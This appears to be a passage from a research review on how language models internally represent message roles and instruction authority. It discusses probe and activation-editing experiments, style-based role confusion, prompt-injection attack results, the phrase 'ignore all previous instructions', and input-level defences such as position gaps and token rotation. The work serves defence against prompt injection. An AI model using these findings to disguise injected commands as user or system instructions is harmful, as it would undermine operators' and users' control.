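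As a made-up example, suppose an activation has only two entries. A reasoning delimiter adds 1 to the first entry, while reasoning style adds 3 to the first and 4 to the second. The probe learned from ordinary documents with little reasoning style, so the second entry hardly varied in its training data, and the probe uses only the first.

| Delimiter | Style | First entry (the probe's reading) | Second entry | First entry minus ¾ of the second |
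|---|---|---|---|---|
| user | user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reasoning | user | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| user | reasoning | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| reasoning | reasoning | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the probe's readings, style has three times the effect of the delimiter and overrides it. But the last column, which a later layer could compute, identifies the delimiter perfectly whatever the style. If style instead added 3 to the first entry and nothing to the second, the probe's readings would be the same, but any linear readout that responded to the delimiter would respond three times as strongly to style. Only this second case has a single feature, and the experiments so far can't distinguish the two cases.

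The overlap is unlikely to be an accident. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a style direction unrelated to delimiters would hardly move the probe. Ye and colleagues also point out that delimiters, style and plain statements about who is speaking all shift activations in the same direction, and that the resulting scores predict what the model does. This is good evidence that the model brings together cues to the same role. But it could do so by giving them partly aligned directions, as in the table, rather than a single shared one.

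#### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle the question by removing the style component and measuring the delimiter's effect again. They would first estimate how style shifts activations when the delimiter and the argument stay the same, using the imitations and their rewritten versions as pairs. They would then remove that component from the activations of new texts and train a new probe to identify the delimiters from what remained.

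The new probe should do no better than chance if style and delimiters share a single feature, but it should still work if they only overlap. In the invented example, removing the style direction leaves the delimiter's shift at 80% of its original length. Style probably occupies several directions, since sentence structure and vocabulary both matter, so the researchers should also remove an equal number of random directions as a control. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy might only mean that they had removed too much.

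An easier version would train a probe on texts in several styles, each under every delimiter. This training would favor a combination like the one in the last column. If the probe could then identify the delimiter in unseen, strongly styled text, the model must keep at least some delimiter information separate from style.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this kind of removal with different features. They use "source role" to mean whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to process, not the label on a message. They removed the component for the channel, which is the external source or setting that the text came from. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe for source role had an AUROC of 0.972 before the removal and 0.958 after. The role direction was nearly perpendicular to the channel component, at an angle of 81.2°.

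They also used a crossed design, placing 60 commands in user messages that asked the model either to execute the command or to summarise it as a note, with and without quotation marks. In the hardest test, they reversed the link between source role and quotation marks after training, so a probe that relied on the marks would have failed. The probe's AUROC was still 0.924 in Qwen and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.508 for a classifier using seven surface features such as length and position.

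Yu and colleagues removed neither style nor delimiters, so these results can't show whether the two are separate. However, the method can distinguish two features that a single accuracy figure would not separate. Even if delimiter information survived the removal of style, that would refute only the claim that the model has a single feature. Later layers might still use the combined signal and not the surviving information.

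### How far style dominates

Ye and colleagues write that style dominates when it conflicts with delimiters. Edelman and colleagues found that models mix cues from wording and structure in different proportions. They describe the earlier paper as proposing that models determine role from style alone. That description is a little too strong, since Ye and colleagues also report that plain statements about the speaker have an effect and that position dominates for Systemness.

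The "Who Said What" task of Edelman and colleagues is similar enough to compare, because it also put several messages inside one. Misleading wording rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash on that task but always fooled Qwen3.5-27B, so style probably does not dominate in all transformers. The four models with role scores, which have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, may be towards one end of the range in how much they rely on style.

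But one group measured activations and the other measured answers, so a model could answer correctly and still have a high Userness for user-style text in a tool message. Edelman and colleagues also call probes trained on single messages an "inconsistent interpretability tool", and their own probes, trained on whole conversations, might give different scores in the three gardening conditions. Those probes succeeded at detecting imitations, but this doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the imitations copied format as well as wording.

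The version of Qwen3.5-27B that Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned against misleading wording would make a good test case, because it learned to answer every question correctly despite such wording. Researchers could put user-style text in a tool message and compare its Userness before and after the fine-tuning. A sharp fall would mean that training can change the relative influence of style and delimiters along the role direction. If Userness stayed high while the answers were correct, the model would have to get the true role from information the probe does not measure, which would be evidence against a single role feature.

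## Identical text under different roles: what survives the controls

At least one role signal holds up under strict controls on wording and position. In 13 of the 25 open models tested in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, text in an assistant message produced clearly different activations from the same text in a user or system message. This signal separates the model's own role from the other two but does not rank the system above the user, so it can't by itself be the authority signal that an instruction hierarchy needs.

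### The same text in three messages

The researchers, at the University of Sydney, used models from 14 developers, with 7 to 320 billion parameters. They prepared 150 neutral descriptions, each 49 to 65 tokens long, of things such as the entries on a ledger page. The texts contain no instructions, no role names and no "I" or "you", so their wording gives little hint of a speaker. The researchers used 75 texts for all fitting and tested on the other 75, which had different wording.

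The researchers used each model's own chat template to place every text in an assistant, user or system message at the start of a conversation, followed by a user message. The text and the rest of the conversation were identical token for token, so the versions differed only in what the template added. In a second layout, which they tried on 17 models, the text followed a user's request, like a reply.

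This is a matched-text design, but the researchers did not train a probe. They compared the activations directly, using a simple model of what an activation contains:

*h*<sup>(*r*)</sup> ≈ *c* + **1**[*r* = assistant] *u* + *ε*<sup>(*r*)</sup>

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and token when the text has role *r*. The term *c* depends on the content and is the same in every role. The offset *u* appears only in assistant messages, and *ε* is everything else, including any difference between system and user. If *u* is large compared with the differences in *ε*, the system and user versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both.

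To test for this, the researchers calculated a ratio for each role by dividing the distance between the other two roles' versions of a text by the average distance from that role's version to those two. For example, if the system and user versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 8 from each, the assistant's ratio is 2/8 = 0.25 and the other two are 8/5 = 1.6. A layer passed if the assistant had the smallest ratio for at least 80% of the held-out texts. A model passed if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network passed, either on the text itself or at the last token of the prompt.

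Thirteen models passed, including Qwen3.8-27B and both gpt-oss models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version was the odd one out at all 64 layers for every held-out text. But the test only identifies the odd one out, regardless of the margin, so distances of 9 and 10 would pass just as 2 and 8 would.

The researchers also asked each model who wrote the message: the model itself, the user or the system. Seven models answered "you" for assistant messages at least ten percentage points more often than for the other messages, and all seven were among the 13 with the signal. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. That calculation assumes the models are independent, although several come from the same family. The threshold for recognition was also low enough that EXAONE-4.0.1-32B met it by claiming 17% of its own messages and 5% of the system's.

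"Its own messages" here means messages with the assistant label. The models had written none of the texts, so the signal follows the label rather than who wrote the text.

### How role compares with one ordinary word

Almost any change to a prompt shifts the activations after it, so the researchers measured the effect of changing one ordinary word while keeping the role the same. They put the text in a user message after a short introduction that called it, for example, the hospital's record in one version and the school's record in the other. For 32 such word pairs, they measured how much the change altered the model's next-token predictions throughout the text.

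The table gives the median ratios for three groups of models. A ratio of 1 means that the two changes had equally large effects.

| Group | Models | System–user difference ÷ ordinary-word difference | Assistant difference ÷ system–user difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No own-role signal | 12 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| Signal, but no recognition of own messages | 6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Signal and recognition | 7 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

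In models that recognised their own messages, changing the role from user to system had only about 2.4 times the effect of changing "hospital" to "school". Moving the text into an assistant message had a much larger effect. The values in the middle column do not tend to rise from the first group to the last, so models with a strong own-role signal do not generally distinguish system from user more sharply.

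The own-role difference also lasts longer. In Qwen3.8-27B, the part of the difference common to all texts was 99% as large in the last third of the text as in the first. The difference between system and user fell to 50%, not much above the 39% for an ordinary word. These texts had at most 65 tokens, so a system label may leave only a weak trace a few dozen tokens after the header.

### Changing the signal inside the model

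The researchers next edited the activations to test whether the models use this signal. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of the first 75 texts differed most. They then copied a text's values along those directions from one version to the other. If a token had a value of 5 along one direction in the assistant version and 1 in the user version, "removal" changed the 5 to a 1 and left everything perpendicular to the eight directions unchanged. "Installation" gave the user version the assistant version's values.

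They applied the edits at every layer to everything from the text through the user's question, but left the header of the edited message unchanged. The table gives the results for seven configurations, each one model in one mode. A figure of 100% means the edit closed the whole gap between the model's answers about assistant and user messages.

| Configuration | Answers "you" for an assistant message | Answers "you" for a user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
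|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking off | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking on | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every configuration. Installation worked in most but had little effect in GLM-5.3-Flash, where even 64 directions per layer closed only 21% of the gap.

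Edits along eight random directions per layer changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points and had almost no effect in the four Qwen and gpt-oss configurations. The control is less clean for MiMo, where removing eight random directions closed 36% of a small gap. Removing 64 closed 68%, so the results with eight directions are better evidence.

With the fitted edits, every configuration was still right at least 93% of the time when asked for the last number in the text or the product of two numbers, so the edits did not simply damage the models. Exchanging the values of the user and system versions did not have a similar effect. In the Qwen and gpt-oss configurations, it raised the rate of "you" by at most ten points.

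This is stronger evidence that the model uses the edited directions than a probe's accuracy could provide, but it does not show that there is a single role direction. The edits changed eight directions at every layer, or 512 in all for Qwen3.8-27B, and took the new values separately for each token. Adding one fixed vector to every token might not have the same effect.

#### A game that never asks who wrote a message

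A model might use these directions only when someone asks about authorship. To check this, the researchers set up a game in which one player picks a secret number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer will pick the number, and the model has to work out its own part from the message's role. It should reply "Go ahead" and wait for the user's guess if the message is from the assistant, or make a guess if the message is from the user.

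The researchers used two versions of the rules. They decided in advance that the unedited model had to play differently after assistant messages than after user messages, and also answer a control question. Five configurations met both requirements in at least one version, giving nine combinations of configuration and rules. In each combination, at least one of the two edits changed the model's part as predicted, and neither changed it the wrong way. With random directions, the share of games in which the model picked the number changed by at most two percentage points.

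But the size of the effect varied a lot. In gpt-oss-120b, removal lowered that share by 100 percentage points. In Qwen3.8-27B with thinking off, removal had no effect on the game, although it had completely stopped the model from claiming the same kind of message when asked. The model must have determined its part some other way. Later tokens may attend directly to the role name, since the edits did not change the header.

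### Could the template produce the difference?

Many templates add extra tokens only to assistant messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template, for example, puts an empty reasoning block between the header and the text. The assistant version might then stand apart only because its opening contains these extra tokens, whereas the openings of system and user messages often differ by a single word.

These extra tokens come from the real template, so a model that uses them is not using a shortcut in this report's sense. But because of them, the signal might mark text that follows a reasoning block rather than the assistant role in general.

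The researchers offer several controls, and some are much more informative than others:

- **Matched positions.** The empty block moves the text a few tokens later. The researchers gave the block's tokens the position ID of the token before them, so the text had the same IDs as in the user version. Qwen3.8-27B still showed the signal at every layer and answered "you" 79% of the time, as before. The small shift in position therefore doesn't explain the result.
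- **Distances between role words.** The input vectors for "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart in Qwen3.8-27B, with a ratio of 0.98 for the assistant. After one layer, the ratio on the text is 0.26. This rules out an unusual input vector for the word "assistant". But the text can already attend to the reasoning block in the first layer, so the comparison says nothing about the block.
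- **Installation in a user message.** A user message has no reasoning block, yet installation makes the model claim it. This is good evidence that the model uses the edited values. It is weaker evidence about their origin, because the researchers copied them from an assistant version that did have the block.
- **Models without extra formatting.** The templates of phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B add nothing but the role name, and both models have the signal. It is strong in phi-4, at 35 of 40 layers. In Granite it is absent from the last third of the network.

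The most direct test is to remove the extra tokens, and the template of Qwen3.8-27B has an option that omits the empty block. With thinking off, omitting the block reduced the signal on the text from all 64 layers to nine, all in the first fifth of the network, and left no signal at the last token of the prompt. By the researchers' criterion, the model would no longer have the signal. Its rate of answering "you" fell from 79% to 10%.

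With thinking on, the signal remained on the text at 51 layers, and the model still claimed 63% of its assistant messages as its own. The gpt-oss models were less affected. Their template uses two tokens to label an assistant message as a final answer, and the researchers prevented all later tokens from attending to them. The larger model's rate of "you" fell only from 97% to 94%, and the smaller one's from 77% to 61%. Replacing the values along the fitted directions still stopped both models from claiming the messages.

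Extra formatting may also explain part of the difference between models. Ten of the 13 models with the signal have templates that put something before an assistant's text, and these ten include all seven that recognised their own messages. At least seven of the 12 models without the signal have templates that add nothing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's template adds a token after an assistant's text, where it cannot affect the text's activations. Consistent with this explanation, the model shows the signal at the end of the prompt but nowhere on the text.

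The Sydney group note that Qwen3.8-27B has the signal, while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. They conjecture that the signal develops when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from outside material, as reinforcement learning on agent tasks might. But Qwen3.8-27B's template also adds an empty block, which the older models' templates don't, so the template could explain the difference. To test the conjecture, researchers would need to compare checkpoints of one model under the same template.

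The pattern has exceptions. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B puts tags around the assistant's text but shows no signal. Gemma-4-31B adds no extra formatting. It failed the test when the text opened the conversation, but when the text followed a user's request, it showed the signal at the last token of the prompt in 40 of its 60 layers and recognised its own messages. The results from Gemma and phi-4 and the masking test in gpt-oss are good evidence that models can represent the assistant role without extra formatting, but the headline count of 13 such models is less certain.

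### Why the model's own role is not authority

OpenAI's harmony format ranks the system above the user and the user above the assistant. A direction for authority would therefore need to place user text between system and assistant text, with a clear gap on each side. The own-role signal puts system and user text close together and assistant text far away. This separation is what a model needs to keep track of its own earlier replies, but it doesn't indicate whether a system or user instruction should take precedence.

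An own-role signal would not necessarily help against prompt injection. A model under attack has to tell a user's request from a command in a tool result, and both come from outside the model. It could have a perfect own-role signal and still treat every tool result as if the user had written it. The Sydney experiments had no tool messages, so they did not test this distinction.

These models may still have an authority signal, even though the difference between system and user is small. A description of a ledger contains no instructions, so whether it came from an operator or a user hardly matters for predicting the next token. The signal might appear only when the text contains an instruction, or only when two instructions conflict. Repeating the experiment with instructions, and with tool messages as a fourth role, would test this.

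Neutral texts also don't test cases where style and delimiters conflict. In other experiments, user-style text kept most of its Userness inside tool messages, so the own-role signal might be much weaker for an assistant message that sounds like a user. Putting real user messages under the assistant header and measuring the same distances would test this.

### The same mistake under another label

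Models also behave differently towards their own text and text from outside. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied why models often fail to point out errors in their own reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions of the prompt, they also repeated the claim in a user message, a calculator's output or a system message, where it appeared inside "memory" tags. A checksum confirmed that the claim was identical, byte for byte.

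The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In ten combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. On the arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It did so 60% of the time when a user message repeated the claim and 87% when the system message did.

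The claim appears twice and close to the end of the prompt, so repetition or position might explain the increase. Chen and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic and also varied the marks around the second copy. The table combines their results.

| Second copy of the claim | Model explicitly rejects the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| In the model's own reasoning again | 23% |
| In square brackets, no role label | 33% |
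| After the word "NOTE", no role label | 37% |
| In tags with the name "x", no role label | 40% |
| In a user message | 43% |
| In a tool message | 43% |
| In a system message, tags with a nonsense name | 30% |
| In a system message, tags with the name "note" | 50% |
| In a system message, tags with the name "memory" | 70% |

In the second row, the copy in the model's own reasoning was in the same place as the one in the system message, so neither repetition nor position explains the rise to 70%.

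The tag's name could also explain the remaining effect. Chen and colleagues credit the role tag with 30 percentage points, the gap between tags without a role and "memory" tags in a system message, but these conditions differ in both name and role. With a nonsense name, the system message did no better than marks with no role. Most of the 30 points therefore seem to come from the word "memory", which is ordinary text rather than a delimiter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the name has the decisive share, although they emphasise the role in their title and conclusion. Testing "memory" tags in the user and assistant roles would separate the two effects.

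Gemma-3-12B is a small, accidental test of this because its template has no system role and turns a system message into a user message. The "memory" tags succeeded there as often as an ordinary user message, at 97% each, so they did not need a system delimiter to work.

The comparison between outside messages and the model's own reasoning is less affected by this problem. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 43% of the time when it was in a plain user message and 23% of the time when the model's own reasoning repeated it. Role could explain this 20-point difference, but with 30 tasks the estimate is rough. The surrounding text may also change the claim's first token, even when the bytes are the same, and Chen and colleagues did not control for that.

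They also tested whether models would adopt a false claim on tasks they normally solved. Qwen2.5-72B adopted it about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning. When it came from a user, a tool or the "memory" block, no tested model did so more than 3.3% of the time. The models did not adopt the claim more often from the system message than from a tool, which is evidence against the system label giving a claim more authority. One added sentence telling Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory as true raised adoption to 70%.

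Again, the difference is between the model's own text and all other text. A wrong step in a model's reasoning also leads directly into its next step, which may make the wrong step harder to reject regardless of its label. Explicit correction measures what the model says about a claim more than whether it noticed the error. With no second copy, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer 77% of the time but named the mistake only 17% of the time, and changing the label had no significant effect on final answers.

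Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's final layer but did not find it. A linear probe was 57.3% accurate at predicting whether Qwen2.5-72B would correct the claim, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. This is a weak test because the probe had only 150 examples and an average over the tokens.

### Predicting which instruction will win

Conflicting system and user instructions test authority more directly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues presented each of their 41 pairs of conflicting instructions in two ways. In one version, the first instruction was in the system message and the second in the user message. In the other, both were in the user message. The difference in how often the first instruction was followed over the second is meant to isolate the effect of the system role.

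Putting the first instruction in the system message made it win more often in three models, by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 20 in gpt-oss-20b and 19 in Gemma-4-E4B. It made little difference in two others. The first instruction won less often in Llama-3.1-8B, by 29 points, and also in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The comparison keeps the wording and order the same but changes the number of messages. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, that change alone reversed which instruction Qwen 3 models usually followed. The negative results may therefore come from the boundary between messages and not from the system role. The boundary is a less likely explanation for the positive results, since it made models in both the Qwen and gpt-oss families less likely to follow the first instruction. Testing the same text as two separate user messages would show whether the boundary or the role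 is responsible.

#### What the probe predicts

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations which instruction the model followed. Every prompt contains both roles in the same order, so these are not role probes, and position in the prompt can't reveal the outcome. The wording might, because some instructions are much easier to follow than others, and a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" can also affect which one the model follows.

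To measure this, the researchers trained a classifier on four facts about each prompt: which pair of instructions it used, which of the two was in the system message, and the style of each message. The table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Classifier with four facts | Best probe | Token the best probe read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 97% | Last token of the prompt |
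| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 95% | Last token of the reply |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 93% | First token of the reply |

Only the Llama figure measures prediction before the model replies. By the last token of its reply, Qwen2.5-7B has already followed one of the instructions, so the probe may be detecting that choice from the reply itself. In gpt-oss-20b, the first token could also contain some information about which instruction the model follows.

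The probes clearly have information that the four facts don't supply separately. But the simple classifier treats each fact on its own, so it can't account for how a style may work well with one instruction and badly with another. It also isn't given the user's task. A classifier given the full text might do better, so 16 to 20 points is probably an upper estimate of what the activations add.

The probes also transfer poorly between categories of conflict. If a direction were a general signal of the system's authority, it should work for a conflict about tone as well as for one about lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, a probe trained on one category and tested on another averaged 50%, compared with 68% within a category. In gpt-oss-20b the figures were 56% and 65%.

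The probes may instead be reading features of the system message, such as which instruction it contains. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that probes trained and tested at the last token of the system message did well, although the activation there cannot contain anything about the user's instruction, which comes later. Those probes must be using the system message alone. They did no better than chance when tested at later tokens, where the model could have compared the two instructions.

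#### Steering towards the system's instruction

The researchers also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system more often, using four of the 41 conflicts. They trained a separate probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions and added the result to the activations as the model replied. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system rose from 13% to 53%. The direction that separated the outcomes best raised it to only 16%.

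An increase this large suggests that the averaged direction affects the outcome, but the direction may push the model towards a certain kind of reply as well as towards the system's instruction. When the system asked for plain English and the user for JSON, a structured data format, the steered model followed the system 85% of the time. When the system asked for JSON and the user for plain English, the rate stayed close to zero. This is what we would expect from a direction that favours plain English, since a direction for authority should work in both cases.

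The tense conflict had the same one-sided result. The scoring program added to the problem by counting replies with few past-tense verbs as present tense, when some steered replies had switched to the future. Steering had an effect in both arrangements for the other two conflicts, about list format and the opening word. This is some evidence for a signal connected to the system's instruction, but it comes from two formatting conflicts in one model.

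## Strengthening the role signal in the model's input

Developers can respond to shortcuts by changing the training data so that a shortcut gives wrong answers, or by changing the input so that the role is easier to detect. Changing the input also affects what a role direction can mean, because the model then receives role information that an ordinary chat template does not provide.

### Repairing one shortcut at a time

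Data augmentation adds training examples in which a misleading cue and the true role disagree. Wang and colleagues did this with swapped samples and with inserted general sentences. Each addition weakened one shortcut. But researchers must find a shortcut before they can repair it, and Wang and colleagues object that the search would never end.

The objection may be slightly overstated. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on some look-alikes, it also learned to reject unfamiliar ones. One fix can therefore cover a whole class of cues, although this one did not help against misleading wording.

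Augmentation leaves the input format unchanged, so the text tokens must still get role information from the delimiter through attention. If augmentation works, a role direction should respond less to the targeted cue and relatively more to the delimiter. Wang and colleagues did not examine activations, so we don't know whether this happened.

### A gap between system and user

Wang and colleagues prefer position-enhanced fine-tuning to augmentation. This method leaves a gap in the position IDs between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets position *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1. The order within each message stays the same.

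In the conversation about Tokyo's weather, the system message ends at position 8. With *d* = 512, the first user token moves from position 9 to position 521.

| Tokens | Ordinary position IDs | IDs with a gap of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| System delimiter | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| "Answer in one word" | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| End of the system message | 8 | 8 |
| User delimiter | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| "Weather in Tokyo" | 12–14 | 524–526 |

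"Tokyo" is still four positions from its role name, but the distance from "Answer" to "Weather" grows from 8 to 520. The gap changes which tokens attend to each other but doesn't change their initial vectors.

The researchers tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and chose the one with the lowest validation loss, which was 512 for Llama-3-8B and 256 for Gemma-2-9b. They compared the method with plain fine-tuning and with delimiter-enhanced fine-tuning, which also trains the input vectors of the markers that open and close a header. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model handled correctly after training on the original data, without swapped samples.

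| Model and attack set | Plain | Delimiter-enhanced | Position-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gandalf summarisation | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama, Gandalf ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama, Tensor Trust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, Tensor Trust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, Gandalf summarisation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma, Gandalf ignore | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
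| Gemma, Tensor Trust hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most with extraction attacks, and with 500 attacks the improvement is much too large to be chance. On Llama it did worse in one test, Gandalf summarisation, but the fall from 90% to 85% is only about six of 114 attacks and could easily be noise.

Swapping the contents of messages still helped Llama more than the gap did, with 96% on extraction and 72% on hijacking. Wang and colleagues regard swapping as a patch, but it worked better than the gap against the shortcut it targeted. The evidence for the gap is stronger on the position shortcut. When the researchers trained on the swapped data and then inserted general sentences before the key instruction, models with a gap did better on every attack set than all the alternatives, including training on similar insertions.

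The weak results for delimiter-enhanced training are less informative than they look. Wang and colleagues suspect that the delimiter signal is still too weak after this training. But Llama's format uses the same two markers for system and user messages, and only the plain word between them differs. Better vectors for the markers could therefore make message boundaries more prominent without showing which role the next message belongs to. A fairer test would give each role its own special token.

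The gap did little harm to ordinary use. On harmless inputs to the password task, Llama's accuracy was 98% after plain fine-tuning and 96 to 97% with a gap, while Gemma scored 100% with every method. The gap also made little difference to the log-likelihood that the original model assigned to each fine-tuned model's replies to 500 everyday prompts. This log-likelihood is a doubtful measure of quality, though, because the original Gemma's own replies averaged −82.74, far below the −34 to −38 of the fine-tuned versions. The score may mainly penalise longer replies.

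#### Role or a better position cue

The gap may have made the position shortcut accurate instead of removing it. Suppose general sentences push a key instruction from position 4 to position 64. Without a gap, the user's text comes soon after, so a model that favors text near the start has little reason to prefer the instruction over the user's text. With a gap of 512, the user's text starts beyond position 580, and favoring text near the start gives the right answer. We would therefore expect success on the inserted sentences whether the model had learned roles or still relied on position.

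A system message longer than the gap would help separate the two explanations. Its last lines would have position IDs that belonged to user text during training, and a model that relied on distance from the start might stop treating those lines as the operator's. Researchers could also put the gap in the middle of a user message and leave the delimiters unchanged. A model that relied on delimiters would still assign the text before the gap to the user.

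Relying on the gap can be reasonable, because the software sets it and a user cannot get around it by choosing different words. When there is one system message and one user message, the gap marks the role, much as a delimiter does. In an agent's session, however, a gap of fixed size would be the same before a tool result as before a user's message, so it would mark only the boundary, and the model would still need the role name.

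After this kind of training, a direction that encodes position also encodes role, by design. This complicates the usual controls, because giving the same text the same position IDs under both roles would remove part of the signal researchers want to study. They would have to vary the gap and the delimiters separately.

### A mark on every token

A delimiter puts role information on only a few tokens, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade in a long prompt. They instead mark every token. The software passes a role label to the model along with each token, and the model adds a learned vector for that role before the first layer:

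input vector = *E*<sub>token</sub>[*x*] + *E*<sub>role</sub>[*r*]

Here *x* is the token and *r* is system, user, data or output. Segment embeddings give the word "Tokyo" a different starting vector depending on whether a user or a weather tool supplied it, while an ordinary model uses the same vector for both. The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that marked which of two text segments a token belonged to. In Llama-3-8B, segment embeddings for four roles with 4,096 dimensions each add only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 parameters.

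Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instruction data without attacks, then tested it with commands injected into the data. System and user text shared one label in this test. With segment embeddings, the model resisted 66% of the attacks on average, compared with 51% when only special delimiters marked the parts. Its score on a general test of instruction following hardly changed. When the training data included attacks, the delimiter version already resisted 99% of attacks similar to those in training, which left little room for improvement. Segment embeddings raised resistance from 83% to 90% on attacks with the command at both the start and the end of the data.

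Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, also mark each token, but they rotate its vector instead of adding to it. Their method has only two categories, instructions and data. It leaves instruction tokens alone and turns the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the entries in pairs:

(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) → (−*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>)

For example, a 90-degree rotation turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3). The length is still 5, and the new vector is perpendicular to the old one because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers tried eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees, and 90 worked best.

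Their main test inserts an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model gets a high separation score if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. This tests role better than attacks alone, because a model cannot score well by ignoring the inserted instruction everywhere. The table gives the scores for four of the six models, all trained on the same ordinary instruction data. The standard version had special tokens around each part and a prompt explaining which part was which.

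| Model | Standard | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Rotation improved the score in all six models, by 12 to 44 percentage points. It also made the models more resistant to attacks, but less consistently. On a set of injected commands placed at the end of the data, the average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, mostly because of Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. On a set of direct attacks on simple rules, rotation made no difference on average.

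Segment embeddings brought no consistent improvement in these experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Zverev and colleagues found that they raised Llama 2 13B's average resistance only from 54.7% to 55.8%, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a rise of about 16 points on the same model and attacks. The two groups used different versions of the training data and chose their training settings differently, and the benefit of an added vector may depend on such details.

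Edelman and colleagues report that Panickssery and Ackerman (2025) also suggested adding role embeddings to every token, and that Su and colleagues (2026) split the roles into separate streams, which gives the model specific supervision about which tokens belong to which role.

#### What the mark stands for

These marks can reflect source authority more closely than a delimiter does. Software could mark a tool result as data even if an API delivered it inside a user message, and nothing in the text could change the mark. But the software has to know where the text came from. If a user pastes a web page into a message, the software will probably mark the page as the user's text. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to cases where the software knows the category in advance, as an email program does with the emails it loads.

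A model can also fit the training data without using the mark. In Zverev and colleagues' template, the instruction is in the system message and the data follows in the user message, so the mark, delimiter and order always agree, just as the older cues do in ordinary conversations.

### Perfect probes and unused marks

Marking every token makes a role probe's accuracy much less informative, because the roles are linearly separable by construction if the added vector is large enough compared with the spread of the word vectors. Suppose the vectors of ordinary words have values between −1 and 1 along some direction, and the mark adds 3 to every data token. Data tokens then have values between 2 and 4, so a cutoff at 1.5 separates them perfectly from unmarked tokens. This separation exists before any layer has run, and the result would be the same if no later layer used the mark.

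Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. To keep wording from giving away the answer, they replaced the data with a random instruction in half of the examples. Probes were 100% accurate before the first layer with either rotation or segment embeddings, but in the standard model they became reliable only after several layers. Yet only rotation consistently improved behaviour, so two models with perfect probe accuracy at the input can still differ a lot in how well they keep instructions and data apart.

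Probe accuracy in later layers is somewhat more informative. It stayed higher with rotation than in any other version, while with segment embeddings it fell to about the level of the standard model. This pattern fits the behaviour better, but the probes could still detect the mark even if the model does not use it. Probe accuracy on the standard model is also hard to interpret, because instructions came before data in the template and the researchers do not describe a control for position.

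#### A direction that can read the mark

A second measurement has a similar problem. Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier to find a direction for "this text is an instruction", using instructions from the training set as positive examples and the accompanying data as negative ones. In the standard Llama 3.1 8B, this direction was wrongly active on 39% of the tokens in instructions inserted into the data, compared with 15% in the version with rotation.

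For the rotated model, all the negative examples were rotated, so the classifier could learn to recognise the rotation directly. It would then give a low reading to any rotated text, even text the model represented as an instruction. A low reading therefore does not establish that rotation made the model less likely to represent such text as an instruction. Training the classifier with the same mark on both positive and negative examples would remove this problem.

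#### Changing the mark

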